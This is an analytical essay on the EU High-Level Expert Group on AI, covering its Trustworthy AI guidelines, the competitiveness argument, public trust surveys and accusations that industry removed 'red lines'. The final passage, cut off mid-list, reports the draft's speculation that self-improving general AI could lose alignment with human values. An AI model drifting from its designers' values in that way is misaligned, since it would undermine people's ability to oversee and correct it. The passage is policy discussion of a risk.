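# The EU High-Level Expert Group on AI and its case for Trustworthy AI

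## The expert group and its framework for Trustworthy AI

The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union (EU), appointed the 52 advisers of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) in June 2018. Over the next two years the group wrote ethics guidelines, recommendations to governments, and a checklist that organisations could apply to their own systems. All of these are based on "Trustworthy AI", by which the group meant AI that is lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life cycle. The documents had no legal force, but parts of them reappear in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence.

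### Why the Commission wanted a group

In October 2017 the European Council, where the leaders of the member states meet, invited the Commission to propose a European approach to AI. The Commission responded on 25 April 2018 with a strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*. It aimed to raise the EU's technological capacity and its use of AI, to prepare for changes in work and education, and to secure an ethical and legal framework in line with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Under the third aim, the Commission promised guidance on product liability, an analysis of emerging legal problems, and ethics guidelines. The guidelines were a small part of the strategy, which also called for at least EUR 20 billion of public and private investment by the end of 2020.

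In March 2018, before the strategy came out, the European Commission opened applications for an expert group and asked for draft guidelines by the end of that year. Smuha (2019) explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that Denmark, Finland, the UK and Germany had each started their own work on AI ethics, as had several countries outside Europe, and a company selling across the single market could not tell whose principles to follow. The Commission therefore wanted one European framework, and wanted it to be more usable than the lists of principles already in circulation.

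Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired the group, and Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer, coordinated its work from inside the Commission. Her article is an insider's account, and in places a defence, but it records much about the drafting that the official texts leave out. The members came from 28 countries and included ethicists, lawyers, computer scientists, consumer organisations, trade unions and companies. Critics later objected to the companies' share of the seats. Stix's (2021) survey of the EU's AI programmes also describes the European AI Alliance, an open forum set up alongside the group where any EU citizen could comment on AI policy.

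The group's rules called for consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissent. According to Smuha, nobody did, although a note on the first page of the final guidelines says that members do not necessarily agree with every statement in them. The group had nine months and met nine times, a timetable that some members criticised. Its longest argument, which continued into the last hour of the last meeting, was over whether the list of risks should include artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI able to learn any intellectual task a human can.

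### Three documents, none of them binding

| Date | Document | Written for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2019 (public draft 18 December 2018) | Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI ("the Guidelines") | Anyone who develops, deploys or uses AI | Voluntary guidance |
| 26 June 2019 | Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI ("the Recommendations") | EU institutions and member states | Advice |
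| 17 July 2020 | Assessment List for Trustworthy AI ("ALTAI") | Developers and deployers of AI | Voluntary self-assessment |

The Commission has around 700 active expert groups. None of them can make binding rules, and the Commission decides how much of their advice to take. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published on the same day as the Guidelines, confirmed that they were non-binding. In the same paper, however, the Commission declared its support for the group's central requirements and encouraged companies and public bodies to apply them. A formal communication of this kind needs the agreement of every Commission department, and Smuha notes that expert reports rarely become the subject of one.

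ALTAI grew out of the Guidelines, whose last chapter contained a first version of the checklist. The group had hoped to test it on real cases before publication but ran out of time, so it asked the Commission for a trial period instead. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the web page that carries the group's text, organisations tested the list from 26 June to 1 December 2019 and gave feedback through a survey, interviews and the Alliance. The group then revised the list.

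### Lawful, ethical and robust

The Guidelines open with the three components of Trustworthy AI. A system should comply with all applicable laws. It should adhere to ethical principles, since law can lag behind technology or differ from ethical norms. It should also be robust, both technically and in its social setting, because people with good intentions can still cause harm with a badly made system. The group held that Trustworthy AI requires all three components.

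Some commenters on the draft objected that trust exists between people and makes no sense when applied to a machine. The group replied in the final text that "trustworthy" applies to the software and also to the people and organisations that build, sell and run a system, and to the procedures they follow.

The group named lawfulness as the first component of Trustworthy AI but gave no guidance on it. The Guidelines assume that everyone already obeys the law and deal only with the ethical and robust components, because the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines in one document and policy advice, including advice on new legislation, in another. However, as the European Commission observed, many provisions of EU law on safety, privacy and data protection already reflect one or more of the group's requirements. A developer therefore cannot always tell whether ignoring a given sentence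 of the Guidelines would be illegal or only unwise.

### From the Charter to four principles

The ethical part starts from fundamental rights. The group chose the families of rights it thought most relevant to AI: human dignity; individual freedom; democracy, justice and the rule of law; equality and non-discrimination; and the rights of citizens in dealing with public authorities. It drew principles from these rights, and more practical requirements from the principles.

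The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) gives an example of how a right leads to a principle and then to a practical requirement. The right to dignity recognises that every human being has inherent worth. People should therefore be free to make choices about their own lives, which is the principle of autonomy. Respecting autonomy in practice requires informed consent, which means that an organisation must give people enough information to decide whether to use an AI system.

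The final Guidelines have four principles, each with its anchor in the Charter:

- Respect for human autonomy rests on the rights to dignity and liberty. People who deal with an AI system should keep control over their own decisions, and nobody should use AI to coerce, deceive or manipulate them.
- Prevention of harm rests on the right to physical and mental integrity. It calls for particular care with children and other vulnerable people, and where one side holds much more power or information than the other, as an employer does over a worker.
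- Fairness rests on the rights to non-discrimination, solidarity and justice. It has a substantive side, a just spread of benefits and costs without unfair bias, and a procedural side, the ability to contest a decision and obtain redress.
- Explicability rests on the right to an effective remedy. A person who cannot find out how a system reached a decision is in a poor position to challenge it.

"Derived" is slightly too strong a word here. The group acknowledged in its draft that it had taken its list of principles from AI4People, a project led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. That project had condensed dozens of earlier principles into the four classic ones of medical ethics and added explicability as a fifth. The list came first, and the Charter then gave it a legal and political basis. That basis was still useful. Smuha describes the decision to build on fundamental rights as an important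 step towards agreement among 52 people who had little else in common, and every member state had already accepted those rights.

### What "human-centric" means

The group and the Commission both describe their approach as "human-centric". The Commission used the term in its simplest sense, that AI is a tool and human well-being is the purpose. The group's draft glossary gave a similar definition, in which human values should always come first and the goal is to increase citizens' well-being.

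The final glossary in the Guidelines is more demanding, because it ties "human-centric" to respect for fundamental rights and to the special moral status of the human being. A system that makes most people better off but violates the rights of a few would therefore not qualify. The glossary also extends consideration beyond a system's current users to the natural environment, other living beings and future generations.

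### The seven requirements

An engineer cannot work out what to build from principles as general as fairness, so the second chapter of the Guidelines turns them into seven requirements that apply throughout a system's life cycle.

1. Human agency and oversight follows from autonomy. Users should be able to make informed decisions about a system, and a person must be able to supervise it, whether by intervening in each decision ("human-in-the-loop"), by monitoring its operation ("human-on-the-loop") or by deciding when and whether to use it at all ("human-in-command").
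2. Technical robustness and safety follows from the prevention of harm. Developers should make systems that resist attack, give accurate and reproducible results, and have a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance also follows from the prevention of harm. Organisations should protect personal data, including what a system infers about a person, and should control the quality of their data sets and who may see them.
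4. Transparency follows from explicability. Organisations should keep records of the data and the decisions, explain those decisions in terms suited to the person concerned, and tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness follows from the principle of fairness. Developers should remove unfair bias, make systems accessible to people with disabilities, and consult those whom a system may affect.
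6. Societal and environmental well-being draws on both fairness and the prevention of harm. Those responsible for a system should consider its effects on the environment, on social relationships and on democratic processes such as elections.
7. Accountability follows from fairness. Auditors should be able to examine the system, its operators should report and reduce its negative effects, and people who suffer unjust harm should have a way to obtain redress.

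The group treated the seven requirements as equally important, but how strictly to apply them depends on the setting. The European Commission gave the example that a system recommending books needs less supervision than one diagnosing cancer, because an unsuitable book does far less damage than a misdiagnosis.

### When the principles conflict

It can be impossible to apply all of this at once. The Guidelines give the example of predictive policing, which may prevent harm by reducing crime but can involve surveillance that restricts individual liberty. Similarly, a company that wants to detect bias against an ethnic group may need to collect the same information it would avoid collecting to protect people's privacy.

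The group conceded in its draft that there was "no set way to deal with such trade-offs". It suggested going back to the rights in the EU Treaties and the Charter, and bringing in an ethics expert. Commenters asked for more, and the final text sets out a procedure. Those responsible for a system should first identify the interests and values at stake. If these conflict, they should acknowledge the trade-off openly and weigh it by its risk to ethical principles and fundamental rights. They should then document the decision and the reasons for it, answer for it, and keep reviewing whether it is still appropriate.

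The procedure treats some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, so nobody may balance them against benefits. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the project "should not proceed in that form". It is doubtful how much these limits restrain anyone, because the organisation that wants to build the system also judges whether they apply, and two firms could follow every step in good faith and reach opposite answers. The procedure does, however, produce a written record that an auditor or a court could later examine.

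### From the draft to the final text

The group opened its draft to comment for six weeks and received more than 500 responses. It also met representatives of the member states in January 2019. Some readers found the draft's tone too negative about AI, while others found it too optimistic. The comments agreed on other points, and the group changed the draft's structure in three places.

The draft's two components of Trustworthy AI became three in the final version. The draft had placed fundamental rights, applicable regulation and ethical principles under "ethical purpose", with technical robustness as the second component. Many commenters complained that this mixed up law and ethics, and some suspected that voluntary principles might replace regulation. According to Smuha, the group appointed a small legal task force to review the text, and "lawful" and "ethical" became separate conditions.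 Inside Privacy's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a comparison by outside lawyers, also found that the final version contained more on existing legislation and on competing ethical requirements, within a more streamlined framework.

The group reduced the five principles to four. It kept non-maleficence and justice under the plainer names "prevention of harm" and "fairness", and dropped beneficence, the duty to do good. Smuha counts beneficence among the group's most controversial points and adds that opinion on it often did not split along the lines of industry, academia and civil society.

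The ten requirements became seven, mostly through mergers. Human oversight joined respect for autonomy, robustness joined safety, privacy joined data governance, and "design for all" joined non-discrimination. Transparency and accountability stayed as they were. The seventh requirement, societal and environmental well-being, had no counterpart among the original ten. It covered much of what the draft had discussed under beneficence, including sustainability and the UN's development goals.

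The group also widened the geographical scope of the text. The draft used the phrase Trustworthy AI "made in Europe". Commenters thought this too narrow because systems built elsewhere can affect people in Europe just as much, and they wanted the framework to cover every AI application used in Europe.

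## The argument that trust would give Europe a competitive advantage

"Made in Europe" was also a commercial slogan. When the Commission presented the Guidelines in April 2019, its vice-president Andrus Ansip called ethical AI "a win-win proposition" that could become a competitive advantage for Europe. *EU unveils ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2019), the news report that carried his remarks, described Europe's AI sector as already behind those of China and the United States. Under the group's argument, Europe could compete on trust rather than size.

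### From trust to market leadership

The reasoning has five steps:

1. People and organisations hold back from AI if they do not trust it.
2. A clear framework gives them good reason to trust it.
3. Trust leads more of them to use it.
4. Companies that build trustworthiness into their products gain an edge over those that do not.
5. Europe, as the home of such companies, becomes a leader in AI.

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence used the term "responsible competitiveness" for economic success that rests on AI people have reason to trust. In its draft Guidelines, the group distinguished trust in the technology, in the laws and norms that govern it, and in the way companies and public bodies run it. The final Guidelines compare AI with aviation, nuclear power and food safety, where public confidence depends on the whole system around a product. Few airline passengers could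 inspect an engine, for example, so they rely on the people and rules behind the plane.

The argument is most persuasive where buyers cannot judge quality. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic systems may be unable to tell which company tested its product properly. The careful company then pays for testing but wins no extra business. A common standard would let the hospital identify the properly tested product and pay more for it. Europe also had a reputation to build on. AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019) presented the Guidelines as an attempt to extend Europe's reputation for safe, high-quality products to AI.

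The argument has a circularity that the group partly acknowledged. Ethics was supposed to make Europe competitive, but the group wrote in the draft that Europe could spread its ethical approach only if it was already competitive at the global level.

### From a "brand" to an "approach"

In the draft, the group wanted to use ethics "to develop a unique brand of AI" and offered the text as a starting point for discussing "Trustworthy AI made in Europe". The final Guidelines replace these phrases with "a unique approach to AI" and "Trustworthy AI for Europe". A footnote to the second phrase explains that the ideal covers systems built elsewhere but used in the EU, as well as those Europeans develop.

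The new wording answered commenters who found "made in Europe" too narrow, but it helps the commercial argument less. Only European producers can use a "made in Europe" label, whereas any company can meet a standard for systems used in Europe. A large American firm may even find the paperwork easier than a European start-up would. European firms might still gain from meeting the standard first, particularly if other countries later adopted something similar.

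Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who had represented the European University Association in the group, was one of the text's harshest critics but defended the commercial idea. In *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), an interview with the German academic magazine Forschung & Lehre, he called the basic European idea exactly right. He said Europe had already lost to the United States and China in some areas of technology, though nobody wanted to admit it. If buyers could not trust American and Chinese technology on ethical grounds, he argued, trustworthiness could be the selling point that put Europe ahead again. He suggested combining trustworthiness with climate protection and the Green Deal, the Commission's environmental programme, so that Europe would show the world how to use new technology for the common good.

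Metzinger did not believe that Europe's large companies meant to do this. He thought they regarded ethical standards as marketing and wanted only voluntary commitments. In his view, the strategy could work only if the ethics were real.

### What the group asked governments to invest in

The Recommendations of June 2019 asked the EU and its member states to put considerable money and effort into AI, partly to get more companies to use it. Ní Cheallacháin (2019), in *An EU Approach to AI*, notes that the expert group considered small and medium-sized enterprises crucial because they account for 56% of Europe's turnover. According to Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* (2019), the group wanted governments to earmark investment for AI, support training, and give smaller firms technical help. It also proposed studying selected sectors and then setting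 up alliances of companies, researchers and policymakers in the strategic ones.

The European Commission's notice announcing the *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* describes public institutions as both buyers of Trustworthy AI and standard-setters. Government purchasing matters to the economic argument because a ministry that insists on trustworthy systems creates a market for them before private customers ask. In *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, the trade association techUK welcomed the focus on procurement but found many of the proposals so broad that readers could interpret them in several ways.

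The group also wanted more data to be available. Public bodies would consider contracts under which a supplier hands back data of general public interest, unless the supplier owned it. Governments would support secure and lawful ways of sharing data, and common standards so that data sets from different sources could be used together. Individuals might donate their data for specific purposes.

The group's proposals on skills ranged from an AI Competence Framework to an annual AI Awareness Day. It also recommended retraining workers through existing EU funds, including the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, which helps people who have lost their jobs.

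Science|Business' *Commission-appointed panel publishes recommendations for artificial intelligence research* (2019) reports that the expert group asked for a strategic research roadmap, simpler and longer-term funding, and more centres of excellence. The group feared a brain drain and suggested letting academics split their time between a university and an outside partner. It also wanted AI projects funded by Horizon Europe, the EU research programme, to commit to its ethical guidelines. The programme's proposed budget was then €94.1 billion, so the requirement would have given researchers a financial reason to follow guidelines that were otherwise voluntary.

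In December 2018 the Commission and the member states had set the main spending target of at least €20 billion a year, public and private, over the next ten years. The group added proposals for a European Transition Fund and for using InvestEU, the EU's investment programme. The Commission says on its AI strategy page that Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe programme contribute €1 billion a year. Member states and private investors would therefore have to supply most of the other €19 billion, and private investors would invest only if they expected European AI to sell.

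### Whether a machine can be trustworthy

In a commentary from April 2019, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger rejected the concept on which this argument depends. He called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because, he said, only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also worried that an untrustworthy government or corporation that owned good, robust AI could behave unethically more effectively.

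Commenters on the draft had made a similar complaint, and the group adds to its reply in the glossary of the Guidelines. The glossary defines trust partly as a set of beliefs about another party's benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability, and partly as a willingness to depend on that party in a risky situation. The group concedes that people do not usually ascribe trust to machines, but holds that people should be able to trust both a system and those behind it.

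Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, gives "trust" a clearer meaning for machines. The paper starts from the philosopher Katherine Hawley's view that to trust someone to do something is to believe they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. The commitment need not be moral. On this account, an AI system is trustworthy if it meets commitments tied to its intended function, such as accuracy, safeguards against bias, and explainability. Documents state these commitments, and monitoring shows how well the system meets them over time.

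Ferrario gives the example of software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After a month of overnight updates, its accuracy is unchanged, but its explanations have become useless to clinicians who need to talk to patients' families. Some of the clinicians stop trusting it. If usable explanations were among the commitments, they have good reason to, whatever its accuracy.

This answers the charge that "trustworthy AI" is nonsense, although the commitments are made by people, not the software. Metzinger's practical worry remains, because a police state could own a surveillance system that meets all of its specifications. The group replies that the owner must be trustworthy too. That is reasonable, but it makes trustworthiness harder to sell as a product feature, because the customer also has to judge the organisation that uses the product.

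### Whether fast uptake crowds out caution

The digital rights organisation Access Now had a seat in the group through its European policy manager, Fanny Hidvegi. Its response to the Recommendations, *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, objected that their overriding aim was to maximise the use of AI as soon as possible. Hidvegi wanted safeguards, limits and enforcement first, and thought the focus on uptake worked against making AI trustworthy.

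The group argued that uptake follows from trust, so by its own reasoning there should be no such conflict. The Recommendations did attach conditions to the expansion, asking governments to refrain from disproportionate surveillance, to require AI systems to disclose that they are not human, and to consider a compulsory assessment for systems that could significantly affect people's lives. However, a government can subsidise adoption within a year, while a new legal duty takes much longer to agree and enforce.

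Evidence from workplaces supports Access Now here. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the professional services firm KPMG. Two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. In advanced economies, only about half of those whose organisations use AI said their employer offered training in responsible use.

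Uptake of AI remains the European Commission's priority. Its 2025 Apply AI Strategy encourages companies and public bodies to adopt an "AI first policy" while evaluating the benefits and risks.

### Whether ethics would hold Europe back

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, thought the group was too cautious. In *EU AI Recommendations Err By Doubling Down on Ethics*, Chivot welcomed much of the investment programme and the warning against "unnecessarily prescriptive regulation". But she found little empirical evidence that AI from outside Europe would be untrustworthy, that Europe was especially good at making ethical AI, or that there was a significant market for it. She also argued that Europe would struggle to compete unless it reformed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law, and that the group had treated the GDPR as a standard without assessing the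 harm it did to AI.

The complaint about the GDPR is only partly fair. Inside Privacy reports that the group asked policymakers to consider whether data protection rules were too rigid about access to public data for research. The group also asked whether the rules protected people too little, because requirements on transparency and explainability left out non-personal data. Asking for a review fell well short of the reform Chivot wanted.

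Metzinger himself thought industry had one good argument against high standards: innovative research would move to countries with lower ones and take investors and scientists with it. A standard for every system used in Europe weakens that argument, since a company that moves abroad must still meet the standard to sell to Europeans. Such a standard does less to keep researchers, who may leave for better access to data or higher pay.

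Chivot's doubts about the market are harder to answer. The argument needs customers who will choose a product because it is trustworthy. The group called its strategy "the path that we believe Europe should follow", which expresses a conviction but doesn't show that such customers exist.

### Trust and use in the surveys

A more recent survey shows that the strongest version of the argument's first step, that people use only what they trust, is false. Gillespie and colleagues found that 66% of respondents intentionally used AI regularly, while Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025), a summary of the same study, reports that 46% were willing to trust it. At least one respondent in five therefore used AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

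A milder claim, that trust and use go together, fits the differences between countries. Gillespie and colleagues report these figures:

| | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI systems | 39% | 57% |
| Accept the use of AI | 65% | 84% |
| Use AI regularly | 58% | 80% |
| Use AI regularly at work (employees) | 49% | 72% |
| Have some AI training | 32% | 50% |

The gap in trust is about as large as the gap in use, and Melbourne Business School notes that the differences between the two groups persist after controlling for age and education. But the difference in trust may not cause the difference in use. The researchers suggest that people in emerging economies have more to gain from AI, which could make them more willing both to trust it and to use it. People may also come to trust a product because they have used it and found it helpful.

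Over time, however, trust in AI has fallen while use has risen sharply. Cyprus Mail's *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows* (2025) reports that 58% of respondents viewed AI as untrustworthy, more than in a study conducted before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Part of the explanation, according to Gillespie and colleagues, is that people trust AI's technical ability to give helpful output more than its safety, security or effect on society. Someone can therefore dislike how AI is affecting the world and still use it to write a report. The Guidelines deal largely with the concerns that such a person sets aside when using AI.

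There is less evidence that a framework creates trust. In the Melbourne study, 70% of people thought regulation was necessary and only 43% thought existing laws were adequate, so people do want rules. People in emerging economies were more likely to find the safeguards adequate and also trusted AI more, but this pattern was strongest in China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, none of which is governed by EU rules.

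Europe does have a good reputation as a regulator. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that a median of 53% across 25 countries trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Majorities in Nigeria, Australia, Indonesia, Kenya and Canada trusted the EU. Among Americans, 43% trusted the EU, about the same as the 44% who trusted their own government. Within the EU, trust ranged from around seven in ten in Germany and the Netherlands to around four in ten in Greece and Italy.

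This is the best evidence for Metzinger's idea of a selling point, but it may reflect people's general feelings about the EU and AI more than their knowledge of any rules. In Poland, 61% of those with a favourable view of the EU trusted it on AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. In Greece, people who were mainly excited about AI were twice as likely to trust EU regulation as people who were mainly concerned.

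### From reputation to sales

Trusting a regulator is also different from buying a product. Pew's questions about regulators and the Melbourne figures on trust and use do not show whether customers choose trustworthy AI over a cheaper or more capable rival, or would pay more for it, so Chivot's question about the market remains open. Axios's *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) pointed out that the global race had effectively narrowed to the United States and China, although many people trusted neither country to regulate the technology. If buyers chose AI from places whose regulators they trusted, Europe should have been doing better.

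Any gain would also have to be weighed against costs. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the field, found that existing tools for making AI trustworthy often require complex and expensive audits, and that adoption is uneven, particularly among SMEs, whose uptake the group considered crucial.

European businesses have been slow to adopt AI of any kind. Luxinnovation's briefing *Apply AI Strategy* (November 2025) reports that 13.5% of all businesses and 12.6% of SMEs use it. The much higher figures in the Melbourne survey count individuals, including employees who use free public tools on their own initiative. Low adoption does not prove that the trust strategy failed, because nobody knows what the figure would have been without it. But adoption was still low enough six years after the Guidelines that the Commission launched a new strategy to raise it.

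European AI has also struggled to find customers abroad. *United Europe of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, stated that the world was not using AI products or infrastructure "Made in Europe". In a January 2024 communication, reproduced by EU Monitor, the Commission still called its focus on trustworthy AI a major asset. It also counted more than 600 European start-ups working on generative AI and acknowledged that they could not get enough investment to train their models and grow. *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act Market Analysis*, from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), describes a "conditional opportunity" for Europe. The conditions include more capital for growing companies, help for SMEs with compliance, and heavy investment in computing and data.

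EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. At the meeting, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe planned to build seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, and needed at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty, according to *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (Xinhua, November 2026). The 2018 target of €20 billion a year would have totalled €200 billion over its ten years.

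*Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (EUbusiness, November 2026) reports that the EU's special envoy for industrial AI warned at the end of the month that Europe risked falling further behind unless it acted immediately. The envoy's blueprint proposes raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030 and concentrating on sectors such as health, manufacturing and robotics. A faulty system in a hospital or factory can injure someone, so buyers there probably have more reason than the average chatbot user to pay for proof that a product is safe.

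## The charge that industry weakened the Guidelines

As soon as the Guidelines came out, Metzinger accused industry of weakening them. The group had asked him to help draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe would rule out whatever their benefits, but the published Guidelines contained none. He called this "ethics washing". His slides for a European Parliament seminar in March 2019 define the term as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid, deter or replace regulation.

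Klöver and Fanta write in *No red lines*, an article that the research organisation AlgorithmWatch published in English, that companies have a motive to prolong debate about principles because it delays laws that might disrupt their business models. Metzinger told them that governments sometimes used ethics in the same way. *The Rules Governing AI Are Being Shaped by Tech Firms* (2021), a WIRED article, reports that the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler cited Metzinger's story in the journal Nature when he warned that industry had mobilised to shape the science, morality and laws of AI.

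### Who sat in the group

Klöver and Fanta counted 23 of the 52 experts from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. With trade associations, the total was 26, half the group. By their count, four members were ethicists and ten represented consumer and civil rights groups. The group had no academic specialist in data protection. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, told them that the German software company SAP in effect had three representatives: its own employee, the trade association DigitalEurope, and the group's chair, Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

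Later counts differ, partly because the membership changed. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) counted 56 members, probably by including both people who left and their replacements. Breton (2022), then the EU's internal market commissioner, gave figures for the final 50 members to the European Parliament.

| Count | Members | Industry | Academia | Civil society and public bodies |
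|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzinger's slides | 52 | 23 | 19 | 10 |
| EUobserver | 56 | 26 | 21 | 9 |
| Breton | 50 | 23 | 17 | 10 |
| Names printed in the final Guidelines | 51 | 15 to 24 | 17 | 10 |

The range in the last row depends on what "industry" means. Fifteen people on the printed list worked for operating companies, from Airbus to the insurer AXA. Including the five from trade associations makes 20, and including two investors, an independent consultant and Ala-Pietilä makes 24. One of the investors, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also funds research on catastrophic risks from AI, so he does not fit well in a group that supposedly wanted to play down such risks.

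Industry therefore had between 29% and 47% of the seats on this list, depending on how they are counted. It hardly needed a majority, because the group worked by consensus and a few members could hold up the whole text by threatening to walk out.

The nine rapporteurs, who did much of the drafting, had more influence than ordinary members. Four came from industry: Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of DigitalEurope, Jean-François Gagné of the Canadian company Element AI, and Saskia Steinacker of Bayer. The other five, including Metzinger, were academics. Consumer groups, trade unions and civil rights organisations had no rapporteur, a more serious imbalance than the one in the group's overall membership.

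Breton defended the selection by saying that the group had to advise on investment as well as ethics, so the Commission needed companies of different types and sizes from different sectors. This explains why companies were included, but not why so few members came from civil society. EUobserver reports that internal documents show the Commission had planned for more civil society members and fewer from companies. The European Trade Union Confederation got a place only after a subsidiary union gave up its own. The confederation's representative, Thiébault Weber, said he did not know the selection criteria.

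### Members' ties to technology companies

EUobserver found that at least nine of the group's academics and civil society representatives belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies, often worth millions of euros.

Luciano Floridi's Digital Ethics Lab at Oxford received money from Google and Microsoft. While in the group, he published a paper on AI principles for which he declared direct funding from Google and Facebook. In 2019 he joined Google's advisory council on AI, which the company cancelled a week after announcing it. Andrea Renda held the "Google Chair of Digital Innovation" at the College of Europe throughout his time in the group.

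Both denied having a conflict of interest. Floridi said he worked with full academic freedom and without influence from funders. Renda said that Google had taken no part in choosing him for the chair and had never interfered in his work. Access Now, one of the group's fiercest internal critics, also takes money from technology companies, so funding does not dictate a member's position. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Toronto, who has compared the lobbying of technology companies with that of tobacco companies, said that academics who are critical of the companies are less likely to apply for posts the companies pay for, so friendlier views end up overrepresented among experts even if the money changes nobody's mind.

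Members who applied in a personal capacity had to declare their interests. EUobserver asked to see the declarations, and the Commission refused because they contained personal data. Breton told Parliament that the Commission had scrutinised the declarations for conflicts of interest. Outsiders cannot check how strict that scrutiny was without seeing them.

### How the red lines disappeared

Metzinger says the group asked him and Bergmann to define non-negotiable values and things nobody in Europe should do with AI. The two held several workshops. According to Klöver and Fanta, their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring of the kind practised in China, automatic identification by face recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Bergmann developed algorithms for Zalando, so the dispute was not simply between philosophers and companies.

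Metzinger told EUobserver that, after several meetings, Ala-Pietilä instructed him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. He said industry representatives had insisted that "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving." Pachl's account supports his. She said that industry members were keen to play down the risks of AI, and that Bonefeld-Dahl in particular had made sure the term "red lines" was removed.

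Bonefeld-Dahl would not comment on this to Klöver and Fanta. She told WIRED that the group's work had been balanced and that Europe had to avoid misuse of AI without stopping innovation, a general defence that does not answer the specific accusation. But both accusers had lost the argument, and neither Klöver and Fanta nor EUobserver cite minutes or a working draft showing who demanded what.

Companies lost some arguments. Members rejected a proposal by Google's representative, Jakob Uszkoreit, to copy part of Google's ethics guidelines into the text, and they also refused to write the document in Google Docs.

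By the time the group published its draft in December 2018, the proposed red lines had become "critical concerns". Microsoft, which had no seat of its own but belonged to DigitalEurope, praised this choice of words in its public comment.

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the final document no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles. This is a slight overstatement, because the final Guidelines still treat some rights as absolute, and he concedes in his own slides that in some situations no trade-off may be acceptable. However, the group no longer named any use of AI that these limits would rule out, and a company was unlikely to name its own product.

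### Four uses in the draft and the final text

The published draft no longer contained the red lines, so it is evidence only of what happened to the "critical concerns" afterwards. In it, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence admitted that its members had not agreed on how much concern these uses of AI deserved, and asked the public for views.

The draft set a useful default for biometric identification. Developers were to assume that people had not consented to being identified automatically, unless existing law or the protection of core values clearly justified identifying them. The group dropped this assumption from the final text and changed the heading from "Identification without Consent" to a more neutral one about identifying and tracking individuals. The final text asked for verified consent only where consent was the legal basis for the activity, so it would rarely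 affect police forces, which usually rely on some other legal basis. But the group also tightened one condition by requiring that existing law clearly warrant the technology, so an appeal to "core values" was no longer enough.

The rule on covert AI hardly changed. People should know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine, or at least be able to find out, and those who build and run the system are responsible for making this possible. The group added a suggestion to use a clear disclaimer, and cut a warning that people who control AI might otherwise manipulate others "on an unprecedented scale".

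The guidance on citizen scoring changed most. The draft dealt mainly with public authorities that rate people's general moral character, and the final text added private actors. The group also wrote that any form of scoring can threaten autonomy and non-discrimination and needs a clear justification, and that people who cannot opt out must have a way to challenge and correct their scores. These changes put more obligations on companies, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account of industry control.

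However, the group also weakened the text on scoring in two places. The draft told developers to build in an opt-out, while the final text requires one by design only where fundamental rights make it necessary. The more important change was in the chapter on rights. The draft chapter said, "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government," which was the nearest thing to a red line in the published draft. The final chapter, published four months later, says only that AI could harm citizens' rights and that these need safeguarding.

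Both versions support the European Parliament's September 2018 call for a common, legally binding position on lethal autonomous weapons. The group made the passage more critical by deleting a claim that such weapons could reduce collateral damage, for example by selectively saving children. But it also deleted the statement that humans must remain responsible and accountable for all casualties.

### What happened to the long-term risks

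The draft also had a section on longer-term concerns, which the group described as "highly controversial" among its own members. It gave three examples:

- Artificial consciousness would mean AI systems with subjective experience. A footnote warned that this could create large amounts of suffering, and that such systems might need rights of their own.
- Artificial moral agents would reach and act on their own moral judgements, which could make it harder to hold humans responsible.
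- Self-improving artificial general intelligence would design its own, possibly more powerful, successors. The group warned that it might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built those values in carefully.

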